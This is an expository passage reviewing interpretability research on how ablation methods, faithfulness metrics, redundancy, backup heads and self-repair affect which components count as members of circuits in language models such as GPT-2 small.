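Component p matters as much as q under zero ablation but not at all under every other method. Zeroing p tests whether the model needs its output in any form, while the other replacements test whether the model needs p to distinguish one prompt of the task from another. Both results are correct, so a researcher has to decide which one circuit membership should reflect.

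The losses of 4 have a different cause. Replacing a component's value with one from a prompt with the other answer removes the right information and supplies wrong information. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. In their example, a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that information it should give each label a probability of one half, but with the component's value from the other input it gives the wrong label a probability of one. Spoofing also covers replacement values that conflict with what the rest of the model has computed. Such combinations never arose in training, and later layers may handle them badly.

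In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied Pythia 2.8B, which can recall which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it picked the right sport about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right.

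The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. Averaging over IOI sentences preserves the signal that the next word should be a name, because a name comes next in every such sentence, whereas averaging over general text would largely remove it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to those who take it as given that the model will output one.

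### Components with a nearly constant output

The amplifier in the example has a counterpart in a tiny transformer that researchers understand completely, because a tool called Tracr compiled its weights from a short program. At each position in a string, the model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Miller and colleagues examined the edge from the model's input to an attention head in the second layer. The model uses this edge only for each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the edge destroys this information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit under zeroing but not under resampling, which leaves the information intact.

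This difference had already affected a published comparison. Conmy and colleagues had tested three discovery methods on the model. They defined the correct circuit as the edges the model needs under zero ablation, but the methods used or approximated resample ablation, and seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues replaced the correct circuit with the one for resample ablation and adapted the two methods that had worked on whole nodes to work on edges, as ACDC already did. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

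In the preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) reports the same effect in a trained language model. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers, mainly for how much zeroing them reduced the margin between the right letter and the wrong one. Zeroing all 12 at the last token of the prompt cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also reduced the margin on rephrased questions, and cut it by 24% on ten new questions.

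Zeroing these neurons removes something the model relies on to answer, and by the usual standards they look like members of a circuit for recalling capitals. But there is no evidence that zeroing them removes anything about Paris. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. The activations are almost the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from their average of 0.12. The most important neuron was also the same for all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

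A control with random neurons cannot reveal this, because random neurons have little effect under either method. Yavuz recommends adding a control that uses values from other inputs. The contrast is probably sharper here than for most components, because choosing neurons by their effect when zeroed favours those with a large constant output. In a second experiment, on two-step questions, replacing the values of neurons chosen this way with values from another question had about as much effect as zeroing them. The replacement values in the first experiment came from questions in the same format, so the neurons may still carry information that would differ in other kinds of text.

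### Faithfulness scores and experimental details

The choice of replacement value also affects the score of a whole circuit. Miller and colleagues list it as one of six choices that define such a test. The others are:

- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to replace whole components, single edges or entire paths
- whether to intervene at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
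- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

They then retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported as recovering 87% of the model's logit difference. Replacing edges instead of whole heads, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, raised the median score to well over 100%. Replacement values from another prompt gave lower scores than averages did, and intervening at every token position also lowered scores. Scores rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. Sentences that open with the repeated name scored higher than those that open with the other name.

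A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. The alternative is to compute a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 0.5, the first method gives 4.5/5.1, or 88%, while the second gives the average of 80% and 500%, or 290%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit thus matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

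These retests rescored a fixed set of heads, so they do not directly show that membership would have changed. Miller and colleagues argue that it might have, because researchers use such scores to decide what to add or remove. A team that saw a score of 150% or a negative score would probably have kept searching.

Circuits in models other than GPT-2 small show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing Python documentation, found by patching in values from corrupted prompts. When the researchers retested them with mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. They had trained these models further to concentrate the behaviour in fewer edges, but circuits in models without that training were similarly sensitive when the test ablated a comparable share of the edges.

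Some apparent disagreements between ablation methods are noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues obtained a statistically significant result on subject-verb agreement with resample ablation but not with zero or mean ablation. When they compared the methods directly, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Zero ablation also reduced the circuits' accuracy to between 33% and 51%, which left little signal to measure.

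### Optimal ablation as a remedy

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have performed a task without a given component. To answer it, a researcher has to replace the component's output with something that carries no information about the input. Zero, the mean and the value from a random prompt all qualify, yet they do different amounts of damage. Since each deletes the same information, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing. They define the optimal constant as

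a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the prompts x of the task

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction when the component outputs a, and L is the loss, which is the KL divergence in their experiments. No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss than the optimal constant. A random replacement gives the average of the losses that its possible values would give as constants, and an average is never lower than the smallest number in it. If later layers respond linearly to the component and the loss is the squared error, the optimal constant is the mean. Otherwise researchers have to search for it. Mueller and colleagues start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

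On IOI in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimally ablating the median head or MLP block was 11% of the loss from zeroing it, 33% of the loss under mean ablation and 18% of the loss under resample ablation. On this account, most of the importance that the older methods assign to a typical component comes from the replacement value. The choice of ablation also changes the order of the components, and so the set that a cut-off would select. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from patching in values from matched prompts with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

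On the same task, Li and Janson found that whole circuits of 1,000 edges had a loss 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The published IOI circuit also did better under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, an automatic search found circuits with fewer edges than the published one and a loss 84–85% lower, whereas under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size improved on it by only 29%. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method because people chose the published circuit after thoroughly studying the mechanism. That argument depends on the published membership being roughly right, which is part of what is in dispute.

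Li and Janson acknowledge that a well-chosen constant may activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms waste capacity, but the backup name movers show that GPT-2 small has spare mechanisms even for IOI. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) gives another reason for caution. One 500-edge circuit for the Python documentation task performed better under optimal ablation than under resample ablation, but reproduced fewer of the model's mistakes. Its faithfulness was 0.65 under mean ablation, 0.84 under resample ablation and 1.04 under optimal ablation. Under resample ablation it reproduced 66% of both the model's right and wrong answers. Under optimal ablation it reproduced about 90% of the right answers but only 60% of the wrong ones.

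### What the metric rewards

A circuit can have a high average logit difference without making the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports a faithfulness of 0.96 under mean ablation for the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, yet the circuit reproduces only 15% of the model's errors. Circuits from three automatic methods had the same weakness. These circuits and the published one preserved 97–99% of the model's correct choices but only 11–42% of its errors.

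The metric affects membership because leaving out a harmful component improves a score based on correct answers but makes the circuit's predictions differ more from the model's. CPR and CMD can favour different circuits for the same reason. Li and Janson prefer to measure the difference from the model's predictions, using KL divergence. A mechanism may lower the model's accuracy on one task but help it on others, and a metric based only on correct answers would exclude that mechanism from the explanation.

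### Varying seven choices at once

The experiments described so far mostly changed one or two choices at a time. In the single-author preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven together on IOI in GPT-2 small. The motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation covering the system's general logic. A circuit could be part of that documentation. Mahale argues that such evidence is worth filing only if a second competent analyst, with the same model and tools, would file something compatible.

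Mahale took every option from published software or research and set the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The full design had 18,480 specifications, each a complete set of choices. Every run with one of the seven discovery objectives crashed because of an error in the software library that Miller and colleagues had released, leaving 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so the remaining 7,561 produced a result.

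A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim like one a provider might file. The claim states whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible claims. Mahale did not use a language model for this step because the model's own variability would have mixed with that of the circuits.

The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 4%. Two specifications drawn at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of the results, and the next, "late layers, sparse", for 28.5%. Mahale then calculated how often claims would still differ if all analysts agreed on one of the choices.

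| Choice held fixed | Number of options | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the metric reduces disagreement most, but well over half of the pairs still disagree. The seed, which determines the sample of prompts, has little effect, so more data would not solve the problem. The table shows only the effect of fixing each choice separately. The interaction between ablation method and type of corrupted prompt accounts for 79% of the variation in circuit size (measured on a logarithmic scale), so standardising those two together might reduce disagreement more than the separate figures suggest.

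### How much of the disagreement is about size

The threshold rule determined circuit size in this study, and sizes ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can have a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.1%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Mahale's counts of circuits at each size imply that about 47% of all pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more. Those pairs could not have had an overlap above 4%, whatever edges they contained. The median overlap of 4% is therefore largely a result of comparing small circuits with large ones, and it is weak evidence that the analyses found unrelated mechanisms.

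The claims also mention circuit size directly. Mahale tried ten other ways of wording or dividing up the size classes. Nine kept a size term and gave disagreement rates between 70% and 77%, so the exact boundaries matter little. Leaving size out of the claim reduced the rate to 57.3%. Leaving it out and also comparing only circuits of equal size reduced the rate to 27.1% (95% interval 25.5% to 28.6%). This is the best single measure of disagreement about where in the network the behaviour takes place.

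Even so, 27.1% is an average of very different cases. Mahale breaks down a similar average, 27.5%, by circuit size, with size held fixed and the size term kept in the claim. At 5,000 and 10,000 edges, all circuits of the same size gave the same claim. At the eight smaller sizes, from 10 to 2,000 edges, claims differed in 34% to 58% of pairs. Researchers mostly publish circuits in this smaller range, so the average understates how often claims differ for such circuits.

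The two most common claims, that the circuit is sparse and in late layers and that it is distributed and in early layers, are compatible if the sparse circuit is part of the distributed one. This could be the case when the sparse circuit has 10 edges and the distributed one has 10,000. On IOI, a strict cut-off might keep only the heads that write the name to the output, while a lenient one adds the many earlier components that feed them. Both claims would then describe the same mechanism at different levels of completeness, and Mahale's description of them as contradictory would be too strong.

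Another doubt is that the threshold rule discarded specifications very unevenly across the four metrics. It eliminated 52.3% overall: 78% of those that used sufficiency, 68% with logit difference, 63% with KL divergence and only 0.3% with comprehensiveness. Sufficiency usually measures how well a circuit performs alone, and comprehensiveness how much the model's performance drops without it. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the results instead of the intended quarter. Mahale disclosed the imbalance in advance but did not correct for it, so the 73.2% figure applies to the specifications that survived and might have been different in a balanced set.

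Comprehensiveness may also explain why some very poor circuits survived. A third of the surviving circuits have only 10 edges, and circuits of that size choose the right name about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Removing such a circuit may damage the model, but few researchers would say it explains how the model performs IOI.

These weak circuits also make it harder to test whether different circuits work the same way. If the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded for their copying task, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Mahale found that pairs agreed on 60% of sentences, but two circuits that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, and the pairs had a kappa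 of 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. For the smallest circuits, however, a kappa near 0 is expected because both circuits in a pair are nearly guessing. Larger circuits provide stronger evidence because kappa stayed below 0.05 even as accuracy rose to 95%, although at that level each circuit makes few errors to compare.

Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, against 42.3% for the random sets. The random sets still disagreed less from 500 to 2,000 edges, but only because of how many components a random set of that size touches. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components of GPT-2 small, so every such set yields the same claim. This effect of size also explains why, over all sizes together, the random sets had the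 lower disagreement rate, 67.7% against 73.2%. Mahale therefore does not treat that overall comparison as a finding that circuit discovery is less reliable than picking edges at random.

The study has other limitations that could raise or lower its figures. It used gradient estimates to score edges throughout, so estimation error may explain part of the disagreement. It left out optimal ablation, which the library does not support. Mahale has planned a smaller version on Pythia-160M, but the published results cover only one model and one task.

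### A rule for regulatory evidence

Mahale proposes a test for whether a claim derived from a circuit is consistent enough to file. The provider first lists every analytic choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. It then runs all the specifications and calculates π*, the share that give the most common claim. The evidence is "filable" at tolerance α if

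π* ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 20%, for example, at least 80% of the specifications must lead to the same claim. The IOI result, at 41.1%, fails at this tolerance and at the stricter ones of 10% and 5%. Mahale also tried a much vaguer statement, addressed to a person affected by the system's decision, with only two possible versions. The more common version reached 72.9%, still below the 80% required.

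Under the rule, a regulator does not have to decide which ablation or metric is correct. But π* depends heavily on the list of choices. A provider could raise it by declaring fewer alternatives or by including many near-duplicates of the specifications that agree. A vague enough claim would pass for any model. The citations and the published program expose these moves but do not prevent them, so someone would still have to judge whether the list is fair and the claim informative. High agreement would also not make a claim true. If every specification used zero ablation, all of them could wrongly indicate that neurons like those in Yavuz's experiment are essential to recalling a capital.

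## Redundant, backup and opposing components

Most of the scores described so far come from changing one component while the rest of the model runs as usual. A component that helps produce the behaviour can score close to zero if another component does the same job or takes over when the first is changed. A better replacement value does not solve this problem, because the problem comes from how the components combine.

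### Overdetermination and preemption

The counterfactual theory of causation, which David Hume sketched in 1748 and David Lewis made precise in 1973, holds that event B depends on event A if B happens when A does and would not have happened without A. Researchers apply the same test to a neural network when they ablate a component to see whether a behaviour disappears. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research therefore shares the theory's known weaknesses.

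In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, philosophers call the case overdetermination. The breakage depends on neither throw, because if one person had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. They call it preemption if Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it had she not thrown.

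A network would show overdetermination if either of two neurons could raise a third almost to its maximum activation, so that ablating one of them barely lowered it. The backup name movers in IOI show preemption, because they do most of their copying only when the main name movers are disabled. Mueller considers preemption easier to handle, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others then affect the output. Overdetermination offers no such starting point, so researchers may have to search over sets of components.

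In a case of preemption, simple ablation finds the first cause only if the standby compensates for just part of the loss. If the standby compensates for all of it, ablating the first cause changes nothing, so Mueller's further suggestion that simple ablation misses only the standby does not always hold. Wang and colleagues avoided this difficulty with the name movers by using path patching, which prevents other heads from changing in response.

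One objection is that researchers cannot test every combination and that missing a few components is acceptable. Mueller replies that the omissions are unlikely to be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, one-at-a-time tests will consistently miss the more redundant kinds. Another objection is that effects in a network are a matter of degree, so a redundant component should still show a small effect. But researchers then apply a cut-off, which excludes components with small effects. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes usually add up, which leaves each cause detectable. A later section covers whole alternative circuits that work without any ablation to trigger them.

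### A worked example

Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when ablated or corrupted. The model's output could be 1 if either component outputs 1 (OR), 1 only if both do (AND), or A + B (sum).

| Rule | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Interaction | Effect of restoring either one alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
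| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The interaction term is the effect of removing the pair beyond the effects of the two single removals. If E is the fall in the output, then

I(A, B) = E(both) − E(A) − E(B)

This gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for OR, 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for AND and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for the sum. A positive term indicates redundancy, and a negative one indicates that each component depends on the other.

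As in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, noising detects both components under AND and neither under OR, and denoising does the reverse. Under the sum, either method detects both components. In this example, the interaction equals the denoising effect minus the noising effect, so a researcher can calculate it without removing the two components together. Mueller recommends using both noising and denoising.

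Removal and denoising together can still miss a preempted component. Suppose again that the output is 1 if either A or B is 1, but that B switches on only when the prompt contains the right information and A is 0. On the clean prompt, A is 1 and B is 0. Removing A switches B on, so the output stays at 1, and removing B changes nothing. Denoising A restores the output, but denoising B only sets it to its clean value of 0, which has no effect. B's effect appears only if the researcher removes A first and then B.

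Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. Under OR, the component added first contributes 1 and the other 0, while under AND the reverse is true, so each component averages 0.5 under both rules. With two components, the Shapley value is the mean of the noising and denoising effects. Unlike noising, it does not overlook redundant components, but one cannot tell from a value of 0.5 whether the behaviour would survive the loss of one component.

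Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning*, estimated Shapley values in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model much larger than most in this literature. Each of its 32 layers has eight parallel blocks, called experts, and a routing network that selects which experts process each token. The researchers ranked all 256 experts by their contribution to arithmetic, then tested the model on school mathematics problems with some experts removed. The intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one, while removing only the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy. The 70 experts may be redundant or may have little to do with mathematics, and their Shapley values alone do not show which.

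### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways that a circuit's edges into one component can combine. The edges form an AND gate if the component needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if their contributions add up.

Most discovery methods use noising, so they find complete AND and ADDER gates but at most part of an OR gate. If an OR gate has two edges, ACDC keeps only the one it tests second. Edge Pruning also keeps only one, depending on the starting values of its masks. EAP scores each edge while all the others are intact, so it finds neither. Chen and colleagues confirmed these outcomes in a toy transformer with two attention heads. A method can return different edges on different runs because either edge of an OR gate is sufficient.

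To remedy this, they run each method with both noising and denoising and compare circuits with the same number of edges. They classify edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. To produce a combined circuit, they add the two effects of each edge in ACDC and EAP, and average the two masks in Edge Pruning.

Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on IOI, year completion and syntactic agreement. Removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as expected if the noising circuit omits part of each OR gate. The combined circuits also varied less over 30 random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two runs differed fell by about 90 with Edge Pruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with EAP. Two circuits of that size can differ on up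 to 2,000 edges, so the improvement is small unless the runs already agreed closely. With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and Chen and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better.

The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges depended on the method. ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of the three types, EAP gave far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning gave mostly ADDER edges. The model and tasks were the same, so none of these results is a reliable estimate of how much redundancy GPT-2 small contains. If the noising and denoising circuits have the same number of edges, noising must find as many edges that denoising misses as denoising finds that noising misses. ACDC's equal numbers of AND and OR edges may therefore reflect the procedure more than the model. The labels also depend on the cut-off,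 because an ADDER edge that just misses selection under denoising is labelled AND.

In a comparison with the published IOI circuit, the edges in an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined heads with different roles, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head feeding an induction head. The three name movers formed an ADDER gate at the output.

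### Interactions inside ordinary patching scores

In a full model, a component can interact with everything else that differs between the clean and corrupted runs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term. They count both effects as positive for a helpful component. If Y is the metric and M is the component, the term is

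INT = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, M clean) − Y(clean, M corrupted) + Y(corrupted)

For component A under the OR rule, this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The sign is opposite to that in the table, so a negative value here indicates redundancy.

The backup name movers have low noising scores because a negative interaction cancels much of their effect. With denoising, other members of the circuit, the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, score close to zero because their signals have little use unless other heads are also working.

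How much noising and denoising disagree depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how the two methods rank the heads of GPT-2 small. On IOI, the rank correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On subject-verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural, it was 0.996 in GPT-2 small. The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and it vanishes if the later layers respond linearly. Researchers can therefore reduce the disagreement by choosing more similar prompts, but they then find fewer of the components that the task uses.

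The interaction was negligible in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled with Tracr. A discovery method's success on compiled models like these is therefore weak evidence that it can handle redundancy in trained models.

### Self-repair

The backup name movers were the first known case of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated a whole attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This compensation also occurred in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so could encourage spare mechanisms. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of whichever token currently scores highest.

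Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary training text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later components. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it removes that effect but lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

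"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair in many late-layer heads across several model families. These results are averages, taken over a million tokens in the case of Pythia-1B, and the repair of a single head varied greatly from token to token. It was sometimes negligible and sometimes larger than the head's original effect, in which case the model did better without the head.

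Some of this repair involves no backup component. Before computing its logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size, a step called layer normalisation. If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, ablating it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. If a logit is 15, 2% growth adds 0.3, which would account for nearly all the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. The computational graph has no node for the rescaling, so a list of circuit members cannot include it.

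Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream. When a head's output is missing, they erase less. Only a few neurons account for this on a given prompt, but they differ between prompts. A circuit that included all of them would contain many neurons with no role on most of its prompts.

### Heads that push against the right answer

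The negative name movers in IOI also contribute to self-repair, because they have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures this by ablating the three name movers, recording how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference rises, and dividing each rise by the total. The two negative heads account for 39% of the repair. Much of what looks like backup on this task is therefore weaker suppression by these heads, while the backup name movers use a different mechanism.

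GPT-2 small may have opposing heads besides these two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, whereas corrupting only the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered it by about 4.7. When the circuit is corrupted, the normal outputs of the other 118 heads therefore reduce the logit difference by about 1 overall. None of those 118 heads is on the published list of negative heads.

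### Arguments about membership

The main argument for including backup heads is completeness. Leaving them out leads to wrong predictions about what happens when the main heads fail, which is a problem for anyone trying to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers in IOI lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight documented backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. The backups also contribute in the intact model, where their combined direct contribution to the logit difference was 0.57, rising to 1.68 after the name movers were removed.

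One argument for leaving backup components out of a circuit is that an explanation of how a model processes ordinary text need not cover its behaviour after damage that never occurs in use. Self-repair also varies so much between prompts that there may be no clear point at which to stop adding backups. Rushing and Nanda discuss a speculative account, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which successive layers gradually improve the same prediction. Later layers would then make up for a missing contribution as a side effect of their normal work. If this is right, many later components could qualify as backups to some degree.

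Negative heads make the right answer less likely, which is a reason to exclude them if a circuit should explain how the model reaches that answer. However, they are active in the intact model and respond to the same names as the rest of the circuit, which is a reason to include them. A circuit without them will overstate the model's preference for the right name.

If a circuit is meant to explain the model's actual output, the case for including negative heads is stronger than the case for including backup heads. Removing a negative head changes that output even when the rest of the model is intact. Much of a backup head's importance appears only after other components are damaged, so whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether the researcher's claim also covers the damaged model.

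### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues include the damage in the definition of their score. The analyst supplies a primary set S of components, and the method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), looks for others that become more important when S is gone. Let z be the model's logits and u a candidate component:

- δ(u) = z(intact) − z(without u)
- δ(u | S) = z(without S) − z(without S and u)
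- score(u) = size of δ(u | S) − size of δ(u)

The size of a change in the logits is its variance over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it, averaged over the prompts. This measure ignores shifts that raise or lower all logits equally, since they don't change the predictions. In the earlier two-component example, if S contains only A, removing A raises the effect of removing B from 0 to 1 under OR, lowers it from 1 to 0 under AND and leaves it unchanged under the sum, so only OR gives a positive score.

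The score covers interactions among more than two components. Gong and colleagues prove that δ(u | S) − δ(u) equals the sum of all the interaction terms that link u to one or more members of S. Testing every subset of S separately would become impractical as S grows, but CoAx needs only two ablation runs per candidate over the chosen prompts, plus two runs shared by all candidates.

Their proof that measurements on the intact model are not enough uses a small example. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have activation 1. The logits are

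z = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is a fixed change in the logits, and q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal. Component n does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b or n therefore changes nothing, and both have a gradient of 0. With the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, they must get the same score from any method that uses only these measurements. When the primary set is removed, the bracket reduces to b. Ablating b now removes the whole of w, while ablating n still does nothing.

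The proof shows that such a case is possible, not that real backups are perfectly dormant. It also applies only to measurements on the clean run. Denoising, which starts from a corrupted run, could find b because b's activation is already 1 in the intact model, but it would miss a backup that is switched off until the primary set fails.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on IOI in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set and the other 141 heads as candidates. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method ranks a random documented backup above a random other candidate.

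| Method | State of the model when measured | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Intact | 0.581 |
| Ablating one head at a time | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP* with GradDrop, a refined form of attribution patching | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removal only | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Both states compared | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since replacing the weighted measure of size with an ordinary squared distance still gives an AUC of 0.905. Because only eight of the 141 candidates are positives, a ranking with an AUC of 0.941 can still have other components near the top. Average precision, which puts more weight on the highest ranks, was 0.557 for CoAx and 0.098 for the best intact-model method.

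Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Gong and colleagues first tested whether any equally severe damage would expose the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and effect on the output. With these as primary sets, the AUC fell to 0.40. They then tested the influence of layer normalisation by holding its divisors at their values from the intact model. The AUC rose to 0.983, so rescaling had obscured the backups rather than created them.

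They also removed the name movers while holding the top eight CoAx heads at their intact outputs, so those heads could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups and 0.27 when they held random heads. By this test, CoAx's selection accounts for more of the repair than the published list does. The published list was partly arbitrary, so some of CoAx's apparent errors may be real backups.

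The results for whole circuits are less decisive. Gong and colleagues measured incompleteness as the difference between the effect of removing the name movers from the model and the effect of removing them from the circuit. Adding the top eight CoAx heads to a circuit without backups reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24, but ranking heads only by their effect after removal reduced it to 0.18. They also removed the selected heads along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. CoAx heads matched the backups' effect on the logit difference only slightly better than random heads did (a distance of 0.99 against 1.24), but they matched the full output distribution considerably better (a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47).

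Evidence from other settings is positive but modest. In 12 tests across four mechanisms, the CoAx ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair 11 times, but the average correlation was only 0.12. When CoAx was used to complete circuits of induction heads in eight other models, the selected heads did better than random ones in all eight, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

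CoAx also requires the analyst to know which heads to remove first, and the matched sets show that a wrong choice can make the ranking useless. For IOI, this knowledge came from detailed earlier work by Wang and colleagues, but most tasks have no such work. The heads CoAx finds are backups for the particular set the analyst removed, so a different primary set can give a different list.

### Redundancy and synergy in ten IOI heads

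Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, avoid choosing a primary set by testing every combination of a small group of heads. They took ten heads from the IOI circuit and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 subsets, with mean ablation for the heads left out. For each head they calculated how much adding it raised the logit difference in every possible context, meaning every combination of the other nine. From these gains they defined three quantities:

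- uniqueness is the smallest gain in any context
- redundancy is the gain when the other nine heads are absent, minus the smallest gain
- synergy is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when the other nine are absent

The three add up to the largest gain. For pairs of heads, the researchers calculated how far the joint gain exceeds or falls short of the sum of the two separate gains. They recorded the largest excess across all contexts as synergy and the largest shortfall as redundancy, so a pair can have both.

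| Roles of the two heads | Number of pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Both S-inhibition | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction and previous token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |

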